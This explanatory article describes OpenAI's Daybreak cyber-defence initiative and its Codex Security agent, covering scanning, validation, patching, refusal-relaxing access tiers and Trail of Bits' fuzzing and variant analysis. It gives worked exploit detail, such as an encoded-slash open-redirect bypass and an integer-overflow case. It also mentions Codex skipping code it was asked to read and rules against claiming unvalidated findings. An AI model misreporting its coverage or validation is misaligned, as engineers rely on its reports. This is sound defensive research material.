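# How OpenAI's Daybreak finds, patches and verifies software vulnerabilities with GPT-5.5 and Codex Security

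## What is Daybreak, and what is it made of?

Daybreak is a cyber defence initiative that OpenAI launched on 11 May 2026. Its central component is software that reads a program's source code, looks for flaws an attacker could use, tries to trigger each likely flaw in an isolated environment, and drafts a fix for an engineer to accept or reject. A language model, GPT-5.5 at launch, reads the code and drafts the fixes. The initiative also includes a vetting scheme for people who want to use OpenAI's models for security work, a group of partner companies, and a project that repairs open-source software. Engadget, in *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), described the launch as a response to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses its then unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview for similar work.

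### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do something the software should prevent. In March 2026 OpenAI listed some that its tool had discovered in open-source projects, including a simple one called "Session not rotated on password change". A session keeps a user logged in between clicks. If a program keeps old sessions active when a user changes their password, the change doesn't lock out an attacker who has hijacked one of those sessions.

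The patch, or code change that removes the flaw, is to end old sessions whenever the password changes. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-35433 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each accepted report one identifier so that vendors and researchers can tell whether they are discussing the same flaw. A CVE number doesn't prove that a flaw is serious or that anyone has fixed it.

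A threat model describes what a system does, what it trusts, where attackers can reach it and what it has to protect. For the program above, it would record that strangers can reach the login page and that the server trusts whoever holds a valid session. A proof of concept is an input or program that triggers a vulnerability to show that it is real. For this program, it could be a short script that logs in twice, changes the password in one session and checks whether the other session still works. Proofs of concept for more serious flaws can crash or take over the machine they run on, so researchers run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where code can run without affecting other systems.

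Developers keep their code in a repository, which records each change as a commit. Codex Security connects to GitHub, a service that hosts repositories. To propose a change to a project on GitHub, a developer opens a pull request, which shows the change line by line. Colleagues comment on it, and someone with the authority to merge it into the project either does so or rejects it.

Security teams had automated tools long before language models. Static analysis (SAST) uses rules to search code for flaws without running it. Fuzzing runs the program on many malformed inputs and checks for crashes. Both would probably miss the session flaw, because no line of its code would match a general rule and the program never crashes. Fuzzing is much better at finding buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside. OpenAI reported one in the encryption library GnuTLS.

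OpenAI's *Codex Security* help page describes a system that reasons about code with a language model and uses tools to run tests, more like a human researcher, instead of relying on either technique. OpenAI still advises customers to keep their static analysis because, according to its *FAQ* for the product, rule-based tools provide broad, deterministic coverage. They give the same result for the same code every time, which a language model does not guarantee.

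### Model, agent, product, initiative

Daybreak, Codex Security, Codex and GPT-5.5 are four different things, though news coverage often confuses them. GPT-5.5 is the model, and on its own it cannot open a file or run a test. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which lets a model read files, run commands and edit code. The model outputs a command, Codex runs it and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next step. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs with network access off by default. On a user's own computer, the operating system confines it, typically to the current workspace, and an approval policy determines when it must stop for approval.

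Codex Security is a product built on Codex. It adds the threat model, the search for vulnerabilities, the attempts to reproduce them and the proposed patches. It is unrelated to Codex's own safety settings. Daybreak is the initiative that includes both products, the access rules, the partners and Patch the Planet, a project in which security engineers use OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws in open-source software.

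Engadget's launch report called Codex a specialised security agent, which confuses the agent with the product. The Hacker News wrote that Daybreak uses three models, although two are GPT-5.5 under different safeguards. These distinctions matter for reading the evidence because a benchmark score measures a model running in particular agent software, while a count of fixed vulnerabilities also depends on the engineers who reviewed the findings.

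Codex Security comes in several forms, which OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* describes for developers. The cloud version examines new commits to a connected GitHub repository as they arrive. A plugin for Codex scans a repository, a branch or a developer's unfinished changes on request, and can work through a backlog of reports from other tools. A review feature checks pull requests before anyone merges them. A command-line tool runs scans from a terminal or as part of a company's automated checks. The branding has since changed, and OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity*, the product page as of late November 2026, lists a "Daybreak Plugin" next to a "Codex Security CLI".

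### Access at launch

The skill that lets a defender reproduce a flaw also lets an attacker exploit it. OpenAI therefore varies how much its models refuse according to who is asking. Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for reducing refusals for verified defenders doing security work, predates Daybreak. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published four days before Daybreak's launch, describes the three access levels that Daybreak started with.

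| Access level | Safeguards | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | General work, including software development |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | More precise, for verified defenders in authorised environments | Most defensive work: code review, sorting vulnerability reports, malware analysis, patch validation |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Most permissive, with stronger verification and account controls | Specialised authorised work: penetration testing, red teaming (simulated attacks), controlled validation |

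OpenAI illustrated the differences with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. A user asks for a working exploit and a document explaining it. At the default level, GPT-5.5 either blocks the request or offers a safer alternative, such as a scanner that checks which version a site runs. With Trusted Access, the same model builds a vulnerable demonstration server and the code to attack it, but declines when the user asks it to run the attack against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool for attacking live targets and tests it on the local demonstration server. Even with Trusted Access, OpenAI still blocks requests for credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems.

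The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly a more permissive version of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI did not expect it to perform better in every area. The full version, released in June, was also more capable.

### From Aardvark to the June expansion

The oldest part of Daybreak is its scanning agent, which OpenAI introduced as Aardvark in October 2025, in a private beta with a small group of customers. On 6 March 2026 the company renamed it Codex Security and opened a research preview to ChatGPT Pro, Enterprise, Business and Edu customers. GPT-5.5 came out in late April, and a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure followed on 7 May.

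The main pieces of Daybreak already existed when OpenAI announced it on 11 May. The launch added a common name, an invitation to organisations to request a scan, and a statement of purpose. OpenAI's launch-era page, *Frontier AI for cyber defenders*, presents the aim as software that is resilient by design, a more ambitious goal than finding and patching flaws one at a time.

On 22 June, OpenAI expanded Daybreak by updating the Codex Security plugin, releasing the full GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved defenders, and starting a partner programme and Patch the Planet. In late July it published the command-line tool, which OpenAI's *Introducing the Open-Source Codex Security CLI* describes as an early release. The tool's own code is open source and anyone can download the package, but running a scan still requires access to Codex Security.

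OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), which announced the June expansion, justifies it by arguing that patching has replaced finding serious vulnerabilities as the bottleneck for defenders. By OpenAI's account, finding them used to take rare expertise and a great deal of time, but models can now search large codebases quickly, and defenders have more findings than they can handle. Before a finding protects anyone, someone has to confirm the flaw, work out its impact, write and test a patch, coordinate disclosure with the people responsible for the software, and get the fix onto the machines that run it. OpenAI wants to automate as much of this work as it can.

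This affects open-source projects most. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that, in 94 percent of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers contributed more than 90 percent of the code added in a year. The Hacker News reported that HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, paused its internet bug bounty programme in March because flaws were being found faster than maintainers could deal with them. Some of the reports maintainers receive describe flaws that an AI model has made up.

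The argument also suits OpenAI's business, since the company sells tools for both finding and fixing flaws. Only three months earlier, in March, OpenAI had identified a different bottleneck, writing that security review could not keep up with the code that AI agents were helping to produce. The two accounts are compatible if both describe a shortage of attention from people who know the code. In that case, a machine-written patch eases the shortage only if checking it takes an engineer less effort than writing one would have.

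### Blue, Red and the billion dollars

OpenAI reorganised access on 10 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in response. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer refusals, and roughly continues "GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber". Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for security work, and takes over the role of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

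The tiers differ in which refusals they reduce. Some refusals come from the model's training, and others come from a screening system outside the model that checks cybersecurity requests and sometimes blocks legitimate ones. Blue relaxes the screening, but the model still declines requests it has learned to treat as dangerous. The cyber models available under Red have had further training to decline less often.

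OpenAI measured the effect on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing authentication or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose successor to GPT-5.5, completed 1.5 percent of them with standard safeguards and 2.0 percent under Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 percent, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0 percent. Blue is useful for ordinary defensive tasks that the outside screening would otherwise interrupt, but it makes almost no difference to advanced requests like these.

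In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised use of Daybreak's models and products, along with training, technical support and partnerships. It aims for recipients to use it all within six months, by early March 2027. Water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers have priority, starting in the United States. How much use the credit buys depends on the prices OpenAI sets for its own models. At the time of the announcement, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak.

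Two more products followed on 12 November. Daybreak Red Team, in early access, is a set of agents that carry out penetration tests on web applications. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026) warns against confusing it with Daybreak Red, the access tier. Daybreak Defense Factory, in preview, uses agents that take findings from Red Team or a company's existing tools, trace them through the code and prepare patches for engineers to test and merge, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026).

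The model Daybreak uses now depends on the customer's tier. According to OpenAI's Trusted Access help page in late November 2026, Blue customers get fewer refusals from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newest general-purpose models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards. Red customers get fewer refusals from those models too. All Red organisations are also eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but they need separate approval for the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on 5 November. GPT-5.5-Cyber is available only to organisations that already had it, and OpenAI will remove it from its API on 1 February 2027.

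OpenAI does not name the model behind Codex Security on the product's help page. The cloud version includes Blue access, which suggests it uses one of the general-purpose models on the Blue list. The French site BuzzArena reports in *OpenAI développe des IA qui exploitent des failles* (2026) that Defense Factory's agents use GPT-6 Cyber. They may use other models too, since OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, which describes the system's design, lists general-purpose models alongside Blue and Red.

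### The order of steps

Through all these changes of name and model the basic procedure has stayed much the same. In the FAQ OpenAI counts four stages, from analysis to patching. Its June announcement adds a check of the finished patch, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page from the autumn turns the sequence into a loop, which also keeps an inventory of systems and assigns each problem to an owner. For a single vulnerability in a single repository, the order is this:

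1. **Threat model.** Codex Security summarises how the repository works, where outside input enters and what the code trusts. The team can correct the result.
2. **Search.** With the threat model as context, the model reads the code and its history for candidates, meaning suspected vulnerabilities that it has not yet tested. It also considers whether an attacker could reach the code in question.
3. **Validation.** Codex Security tries to reproduce likely candidates in a sandbox and keeps the logs as evidence. If the attempt succeeds, it marks the finding as validated. If the attempt fails, the finding stays unvalidated, and engineers can see what the system tried.
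4. **Patch.** It drafts a small change to the code that addresses the cause of the flaw.
5. **Verification.** Where it can, it adds a test that fails before the patch and passes afterwards. If it cannot create a reliable test safely, it records that gap in the evidence.
6. **Human decision.** An engineer reads the finding, the evidence and the proposed change, and decides whether to turn it into a pull request and merge it. Codex Security does not apply patches to the repository on its own.

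## How does Codex Security look for vulnerabilities?

The cloud version first clones the connected repository into a temporary container, a sandbox that the system deletes when the job ends. The project doesn't have to compile at this stage because, according to OpenAI, the product can produce findings from the code and its history alone. The product may build the program later if that helps to reproduce a suspected vulnerability.

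### Building the threat model

Codex Security then drafts the threat model. The language model summarises the repository's architecture and the points where outside input enters, and classifies the repository by type. Specialised extractors pull out further details. OpenAI doesn't list the extractors, but they presumably collect facts about trust boundaries, risky components and assumptions about authentication, since the finished document covers these. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, such as from a visitor's browser to the server. The system merges the results into a "project overview", which it uses for the rest of the scan.

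The overview can be very short. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* gives a four-sentence sample describing a public interface for account changes. The interface accepts JSON requests and file uploads, relies on an internal service to check identities, and writes billing changes through another. The sample's last sentence lists identity checks, upload handling and the trust between services as priorities for the review.

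An overview drafted from code will miss facts that the code doesn't contain. For example, whether strangers can reach an administration page may depend on a firewall configured elsewhere. The team can edit the overview, and OpenAI recommends doing so first when findings miss the areas the team cares about or turn up in unexpected places. OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* puts this review after the initial scan, so the first findings rest on the unedited draft and the team's corrections affect later scans.

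In the plugin, a user can also supply this context as a finished threat model, which Codex keeps unchanged. According to Tessl's *threat-model*, a copy of OpenAI's instructions for this phase, an AGENTS.md file (project instructions for coding agents) or SECURITY.md file (a project's security policy) can also serve as the threat model if it is specific enough. OpenAI tells Codex to keep hypotheses separate from findings, so the threat model may record that an attacker could reach a file parser, but Codex shouldn't treat this as evidence that the parser is broken.

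Some of the best evidence that threat models help comes from Trail of Bits, the security firm that runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI. Its *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) calls a threat-model file the most effective resource for the firm's searches, because the file defines a valid bug without prescribing how to find one. The firm bases this judgement on experience and did not run a controlled comparison. One search was for a way to run code remotely through kubernetes-client, a library for programs that manage clusters of servers. The instructions excluded any attack that required control of the victim's local configuration, credentials or source code. An attacker with that control already has much of what the attack would gain, so reporting such a "vulnerability" would waste a maintainer's time.

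### Cloud, standard, deep and change-only scans

In the cloud version, the user chooses a branch and a history window, which sets how far back the scan goes. Codex Security begins with the newest commits and works backwards. A longer window gives it more context but makes the first scan slower.

Reviewing code one commit at a time gives the model a small change to compare with the rest of the system. It also shows the code before and after, so a deleted security check is easy to see. But old code presumably gets less attention if nobody has changed it within the window.

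The plugin runs in Codex on the copy of the code that the user has open, and can examine that code in its current state. Since June, it has also worked on code with no Git history. It offers three kinds of scan.

| Scan | What it covers | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | One branch of a connected GitHub repository | Commit by commit through the chosen history, then new commits |
| Plugin, standard | A repository or one folder | Runs the complete workflow once |
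| Plugin, deep | A repository or one folder | Repeats the search with independent workers and combines the results |
| Plugin, change-only | Uncommitted changes, a commit, a branch or a pull request | Reads every changed source file and the code that directly supports it |

A change-only scan can follow a changed function into the code that calls it, but OpenAI does not let it become an audit of the whole repository. OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan* recommends a standard scan for a first look at a codebase. For a large repository with many products, it suggests starting with one service or component that has a clear owner.

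The command-line tool uses the same scanner as the plugin. Trilogy AI's *OpenAI Open-Sourced the Codex Security CLI* (2026) examined the published code and found that the tool includes a copy of the plugin and that its default model by August was GPT-5.6 Sol. It also warns that two runs of the same scanner can return different findings.

Deep scans are meant to reduce that variation. Suppose one pass has a 30 percent chance of finding a particular flaw. If the passes are independent, the chance that at least one of six finds it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 percent. Real passes are not fully independent because they use the same model and instructions, and more passes won't help if the model cannot recognise the flaw.

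The first version, which OpenAI described in *Deep Security Scan* in May 2026, used six workers in each round. Each worker wrote its own threat model and searched the whole repository without seeing the others' results. The coordinating agent gave them all the same brief, and OpenAI barred it from adding hints or looking for flaws itself while they worked. After each round, the agent merged duplicate candidate flaws. It could merge two only if one fix would remove both, so a login bypass and an unsafe file path in the same feature stayed separate.

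The search stopped when a complete round added no new candidates, or after ten rounds, for a maximum of 60 passes. A round with no new candidates meant that this kind of pass had stopped finding them, but the code could still have flaws.

At first a deep scan had to cover a whole repository, but OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin changelog* (2026) records support for single folders from June. In the May version, the workers only searched for vulnerabilities, and the main validation happened once, after the last merge. In OpenAI's later version, which Tessl's *deep-security-scan* reproduces, each worker completes an entire standard scan, including validation, and the coordinator combines the validated findings.

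### What OpenAI tells the model to do

OpenAI publishes the plugin's instructions as skill files, text documents that Codex loads when it starts a task. Copies on several websites show how the instructions changed during 2026. The instructions also apply to the command-line tool, but the cloud version may use different ones.

In the May version of *Security Scan*, OpenAI told the model to complete threat modelling, discovery, validation and attack-path analysis, in that order. Attack-path analysis works out whether a realistic attacker could reach a flaw and how much damage it would do. The model could not read the instructions for a later phase until it had finished the current one.

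Much of the file concerned coverage. The model had to set itself the goal of continuing until every file in scope had either a review receipt or a written reason for leaving it out. It also had to keep a ledger of risky areas and close each entry as reportable, suppressed, not applicable or deferred. Finding one flaw did not close neighboring entries. With the user's permission, Codex could start subagents, which were copies of the agent that each handled one file or a small group.

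Trail of Bits' experience suggests why OpenAI wanted so many records. Its engineers noticed that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when asked to read everything. They built a tool called aicov that tracks which lines Codex has read, which is stronger evidence of coverage than a receipt the model writes about its own work.

Most of the discovery instructions warn the model about ways it could miss a flaw. In the August version, which Tessl's *finding-discovery* reproduces, OpenAI tells the model to trust the code over the commit message, since a message can be incomplete or misleading. If many parts of a program call the same unsafe function, the model has to list each call separately, because fixing one may leave the others exposed. It must not drop a possible flaw merely because the affected feature is outdated or documented as dangerous.

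OpenAI tells the model to look for single sign-on code that validates one object and then returns another. In single sign-on, a company's login service sends another site a signed statement of who the user is. A message can contain several such statements, and a flawed program might check the signature on one but then use the first in the list, which an attacker may have added.

For each candidate vulnerability, the model records what the attacker controls, where the harm could occur, the likely impact, the nearest security check and why that check fails. General remarks that something "needs more validation" and complaints about untidy code don't count as candidates.

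OpenAI has since rewritten the standard scan. According to OpenAI's *security-scan* (2026), one agent now does a general audit while the main agent maps the system's security boundaries and has specific questions investigated in parallel. skills.sh's *finding-discovery* (2026), a copy of the newer discovery instructions, shows that OpenAI also dropped the ranked lists and receipts from ordinary reviews of changes. The rewrite fits Trail of Bits' advice to describe the desired result in detail and leave the method to the model. It probably also saves computation.

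### A redirect that passes the check

A flaw called an open redirect shows what the model has to work out when it reads code. It can occur when a site sends users back to the page they wanted after they log in. The login form sends the server a JSON message with a field called `redirect_url`, which may hold a path such as `/account`. The server must make sure that the path stays on its own site. Otherwise an attacker could share a link to the real login page with a different destination filled in, and users who had just logged in would land on a convincing copy of that page that asked for their password again.

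The server checks the value against the pattern `^/(?!/)[\w%./-]*$`. The value must start with a slash, and `(?!/)` rejects it if the next character is also a slash, because a browser treats `//example.com` as the address of another site and `/example.com` as a page on the current one. The rest of the value can contain only letters, digits, underscores, percent signs, dots, slashes and hyphens.

After the check, the server URL-decodes the value and redirects the browser to the result. URL encoding writes a character as a percent sign and a two-digit code, so a space becomes `%20` and a slash becomes `%2F`. The pattern allows percent signs because legitimate paths can contain encoded characters.

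| Value in `redirect_url` | Pattern check | After decoding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/account` | Passes | `/account` | The user's account page |
| `//example.com` | Fails | Never decoded | No redirect |
| `/%2Fexample.com` | Passes | `//example.com` | Another site |

In the last row, the value starts with one slash followed by a percent sign, so the pattern accepts it. Decoding then creates the second slash that the pattern was meant to exclude. If the server decoded the value before checking it, the pattern would reject `//example.com`. The lines of code each work as written, and the flaw comes from their order.

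Many static analysis tools look for such flaws by tracing data flow. They begin at a source, where untrusted input enters, and follow the data through the program. They report a flaw if the data reaches a sink, an operation that could cause harm, without passing a suitable check. Here the source is `redirect_url` and the sink is the redirect, with the pattern check and the decoding between them.

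That trace is accurate but doesn't show whether the site is safe. If the tool counts the pattern as a suitable check, it misses the flaw. If it doesn't, it will also report sites that decode first and check properly. To tell the flawed site from the safe ones, the tool has to determine what the pattern guarantees and whether that still holds after decoding.

OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) uses this check-then-decode sequence to argue that the hardest vulnerabilities usually arise where code appears to enforce a rule but the check doesn't guarantee what the system relies on, rather than from data-flow problems. It cites CVE-2024-29041, a vulnerability in Express, a popular toolkit for building web servers. Malformed addresses could get past common allowlists (lists of permitted destinations) because Express encoded a redirect target one way and the receiving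 software interpreted it another way.

Once an engineer knows about the mistake in this example, they can write a rule that flags any decoding after a check. A model is most useful for mistakes that nobody has written a rule for yet.

### Reading, fuzzing and solving

OpenAI describes several techniques the model can choose from. The model begins by reading the relevant code in the context of the whole repository and looking for places where the code behaves differently from how its developers intended. Comments help show that intention, but the model shouldn't treat them as proof. According to OpenAI, a comment saying the line below is not a bug doesn't deter the model if the bug is real.

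The model can also extract a small slice of code and write a fuzzer for it. For the redirect, the slice would contain only the pattern and the decoding step. The fuzzer would generate strings, keep those that the pattern accepts, decode them and check whether a browser would leave the site. After the first slash, the pattern allows 67 different characters, which are letters, digits, the underscore and four other symbols. If the fuzzer picks among them at random, about one string in 150,000 will begin with `/%2F` or `/%2f`. A computer can test that many strings on such a small slice in seconds, much faster than it could send each one through the whole login process.

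Random testing works less well when only a handful of inputs out of billions cause the fault. For these cases OpenAI gives the model a Python environment with z3, a constraint solver. The model writes down conditions, and z3 tries to find values that meet all of them or to prove that none exist. For the redirect, the question would be whether any string *s* satisfies both of these:

- the pattern accepts *s*;
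- decode(*s*) begins with two slashes.

The string `/%2Fexample.com` satisfies both, so the check doesn't guarantee what the site needs. If z3 proved that no such string existed, the result would hold only for the conditions the model wrote down. A mistake in translating the code into conditions could hide the flaw.

OpenAI finds the solver especially useful for integer overflows, where a number grows too large for the space that holds it and wraps round. For example, a program might read a record count, multiply it by 16 to get the size in bytes, and check that the size is below a limit. In 32-bit arithmetic, a count of 268,435,456 gives a size of 2³², which wraps round to zero and passes the check. A solver can calculate that count, which a random fuzzer could easily miss.

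All of these produce evidence that a flaw exists, either an argument or a test of an isolated piece of code. Codex Security then tries to reproduce the suspected flaw in the running program where it can.

### Why OpenAI does not start from a static analysis report

Codex Security's model doesn't start by investigating a report from a static analysis tool. OpenAI gave three reasons for this choice in March.

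A report shows where another tool has already looked. OpenAI expects a model that starts from it to spend too much effort in the same places and to miss types of flaw that the tool can't describe. A report also contains assumptions about which checks are effective. If a tool has classified the redirect pattern as a suitable check, the model may try to confirm or dismiss that conclusion instead of investigating the code afresh. OpenAI's last reason is that if every scan began with another tool's findings, the company could not easily tell what its own system had discovered, and would find it harder to improve that system.

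The measurement problem matters more to OpenAI than to its customers, who mainly want to find as many real flaws as possible. The other two reasons are plausible, but OpenAI supports them with argument and examples rather than by comparing scans that started from a report with scans that didn't.

Trail of Bits found some indirect support for the worry about narrowing the search. When its engineers gave Codex the exact root cause of a known bug and asked for similar ones, Codex found nothing. When they cut the description to one sentence about the general class of bug, it found many, and they reported nine. A static analysis finding, which typically names a file, a line and a rule, is closer to the exact description than to the single sentence. But the engineers were only looking for bugs similar to a known one, and a full scan that used a static analysis report as one of several inputs might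 not have the same problem.

OpenAI still advises customers to run static analysis tools alongside Codex Security, in part to enforce coding standards. Since June, the plugin has accepted findings from those tools, along with security advisories, bug bounty reports and tickets from systems such as Jira. Without another scan, it can check each claim against the current code and return a verdict on each, plus a list in order of priority.

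This doesn't contradict the March argument. A team with 500 unresolved alerts has to start from those alerts to find out which are real, but finding what its tools have missed requires a search that doesn't depend on those tools.

OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) gives an example of the first approach, though it does not use Codex Security. Alerts from two static analysis tools, Semgrep and Bandit, go to a group of AI agents. One agent assigns each alert to a specialist in injection, authentication or configuration, and a separate agent reviews the specialists' conclusions.

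In one case the code read a login token without checking its signature, but it had also called another service to verify the token. The code for that service wasn't among the files the agents could read, so the alert stayed marked for further review. The agents examined only what the scanners had flagged, with five Semgrep rules in use, which limits the method's ability to discover new flaws.

### How Trail of Bits searched with GPT-5.5-Cyber

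Trail of Bits' engineers did more than read code. They mostly used `/goal`, a Codex feature that gives the model an objective and lets it work through many steps until it meets a stated condition. Their results came from security specialists directing GPT-5.5-Cyber, so a customer may get less from a standard scan.

The best-known example concerns zlib, a compression library that much other software relies on. The engineers asked the model to find a particular class of dangerous bug but didn't specify a method. According to Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), the model judged that rereading the source code would be a poor use of effort because so many people had already reviewed it, so it built a set of fuzzing tools instead.

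The model first compiled zlib with sanitisers, which add checks to a program so that it reports memory errors that might otherwise go unnoticed. It took unusual inputs from zlib's existing tests as starting points for the fuzzer. Then it wrote harnesses for about a dozen entry points. Each harness is a small program that feeds inputs to one part of the library. The model also compiled zlib with different options switched on, because the default build leaves out some of the code.

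Zlib already had a fuzzing harness, which passes random data to its file functions. The model's most successful harness instead simulated an operating system that temporarily can't accept more data. This put zlib into valid but unusual states that random input alone would not create, and the harness found bugs in those states.

The model also rejected a crash it had found early on. The crash was real, but it could happen only if another program used zlib in an extremely unlikely way. In Trail of Bits' experience, weaker models tend to report such crashes as vulnerabilities.

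The work took less than a day. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* estimates that one of the firm's fuzzing experts would have needed two to three weeks, while OpenAI's account of the same work gives the estimate as at least several weeks. Nobody tested the estimate by building the same lab by hand, and OpenAI funds the researchers in the project. Still, Trail of Bits specialises in this kind of work, and even if its estimate were much too high, the time saved would be substantial.

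The accounts differ more on how much help the model needed. Trail of Bits writes that the model worked without being given the steps. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes repeated runs in which engineers set the objectives and refined the prompts. Trail of Bits' July post on `/goal` adds that during its audit of zlib, Codex kept returning to the areas it had found first. When the engineers also asked for wider coverage, Codex focused on that and got worse at finding bugs. They solved this by having Codex identify the five most promising areas, then assigning a separate session to each and one more to explore the rest. The model chose and built the tools, but people still had to organise the search.

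#### Variants of old bugs

Programmers often make the same mistake in more than one place, and a fix may cover only the place that someone reported. Searching for the others is called variant analysis. Engineers at Trail of Bits automated it for the Rust compiler, which turns code written in the Rust programming language into something a computer can run.

Their system downloaded every issue that Rust's maintainers had labelled as critical. It started a separate Codex session for each one, with a one-sentence description of the risk. Before searching, each session checked whether the original issue was a security problem, and skipped it if not. Two AI judges, using different models, then examined every candidate, and both had to accept it. After a check for duplicates, engineers decided what to submit.

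The firm also turned past CVEs from each project into rules for Semgrep. A rule had to flag the vulnerable version of the code but not the patched one, so the engineers could easily test whether it described the flaw correctly. The rules then flagged 11 possible variants across several projects. The model wrote the rules and Semgrep then applied them cheaply and consistently to large amounts of code, which is the reverse of the order OpenAI had rejected.

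#### Comparing programs that should agree

Differential testing sends identical inputs to several cryptographic libraries and compares the results. The libraries implement the same standards, so their results should match. If one accepts a security certificate that another rejects, at least one of them may be wrong.

Each library has its own functions and data formats, so engineers have to write code that connects each one to a common test program. Codex wrote and revised this code. OpenAI says the team had useful results within days, while such work has historically taken weeks or months. The comparison uncovered an issue in how pyca/cryptography, a widely used Python library, handled the encryption method AES-GCM, and several issues in the handling of X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity.

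Differential testing can't detect a mistake that all the libraries share, and a disagreement between them may only mean that the standard is unclear. So the teams also had Codex write tests from the published specifications, which revealed more cases where the software didn't follow them.

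## How does it test whether a suspected vulnerability is real?

In the validation step, Codex Security ranks the suspected vulnerabilities and tries to trigger the likely ones, because a flaw that looks convincing in the code may not exist. A check in another file may stop the attack, or the underlying framework may handle the input differently than the model expected.

### Reproducing the flaw

In the cloud version, each validation job runs in a clean container. Most tests need a running program, so Codex Security may now try to build the project. It then runs the commands or tests it has proposed for the finding and records the result. OpenAI lists what it keeps as evidence:

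- whether the attempt succeeded
- the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops (usually zero for success)
- everything the program printed, including error messages
- test results and any files the attempt produced, such as a crash log

Codex Security attaches this record to the finding.

If a team gives Codex Security an environment tailored to its project, the product can test a suspected flaw in the running system and may produce a working proof of concept. The environment matters because many programs won't run without a database, a particular compiler or the right configuration. OpenAI says a first scan can take several hours, or several days for a large repository, depending partly on how many findings go to validation.

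According to Tessl's *Security Validation*, a copy of OpenAI's instructions for the plugin, the model first writes at most five criteria for judging the suspected vulnerability. It then chooses the strongest realistic method for testing it.

| Method | When the model should use it |
|---|---|
| Build a debug version and try to crash it | Suspected memory corruption, parser errors or denial of service |
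| Run the program under a memory checker | A suspected memory error that doesn't show itself immediately |
| Trace the program in a debugger | The program runs, but the route from input to harm is unclear |
| Write a small test | The project already has tests that reach the code |
| Attack through a real interface | A user can reach the code through a web request, a command or a file |
| Trace the code by reading it | Running the program is impossible or would take too much effort |

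The model should test the original code instead of a simplified rewrite, which might lack the check that makes the real program safe. If the build fails or a dependency is missing, the model must not count that against the finding. It has to base its confidence on the evidence, not on how dangerous the type of bug sounds. OpenAI also forbids the model from implying that it validated a finding when it did not.

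Most of these rules already appear in *Security Validation*, a copy from May 2026. A shorter version, skills.sh's *Security Validation* (2026), drops the ranking of methods and tells the model to read or run the code, whichever would settle the doubt. The model can also reuse a team's reason for dismissing an earlier finding, but only if it still holds for the current code.

"Validation" is a looser standard in the plugin than in the cloud version. The cloud version marks a finding as validated when it has reproduced the flaw. The plugin can validate a finding through a careful reading of the code alone, so an engineer needs to check which method the report gives. Reproducing a flaw with the plugin can mean running unfamiliar code on the engineer's own computer, and OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin* advises users to review the commands involved before approving them.

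### Testing the redirect

The open redirect from the previous section needs only a short test. Codex Security could start the server in the container, create a test account and log in with `redirect_url` set to `/%2Fexample.com`. Without following the redirect, the test would then read the `Location` header of the server's response, which contains the address a browser would load next.

Two more logins make the result easier to trust:

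| Value submitted | Expected result if the flaw is real | What it confirms |
|---|---|---|
| `/account` | `Location` is `/account` | Login and redirection work |
| `//example.com` | No redirect | The pattern check is running |
| `/%2Fexample.com` | `Location` is `//example.com` | An encoded slash gets past the check |

The test has to interpret the last address as a browser would. A test that only searched the header for the text `https://example.com` would miss the flaw.

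The test also has to send the value in the right place. The login form puts `redirect_url` in a JSON message, where `%2F` stays as it is until the server decodes it. Web frameworks usually decode values in a page's address before the program sees them. If the test put the string in the address, the check could receive `//example.com` and correctly reject it, and the test would miss the vulnerability in the real login form.

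### Can an attacker reach it, and how much harm would it do?

A successful test shows only that the browser leaves the site. In its next phase, attack-path analysis, the plugin assesses how much this matters.

*Security Attack Path Analysis*, a copy of OpenAI's instructions from May, lists the steps in order. The model starts with the threat model and establishes whether the affected code belongs to a real product, how outsiders could reach it, what privileges they would need and which defences stand in the way. It then looks for the strongest evidence against its own analysis, for example that only administrators can open the affected page. Next, it rates impact and likelihood. Finally, it applies a fixed set of policy rules to the facts and the rating, and drops any finding marked "ignore".

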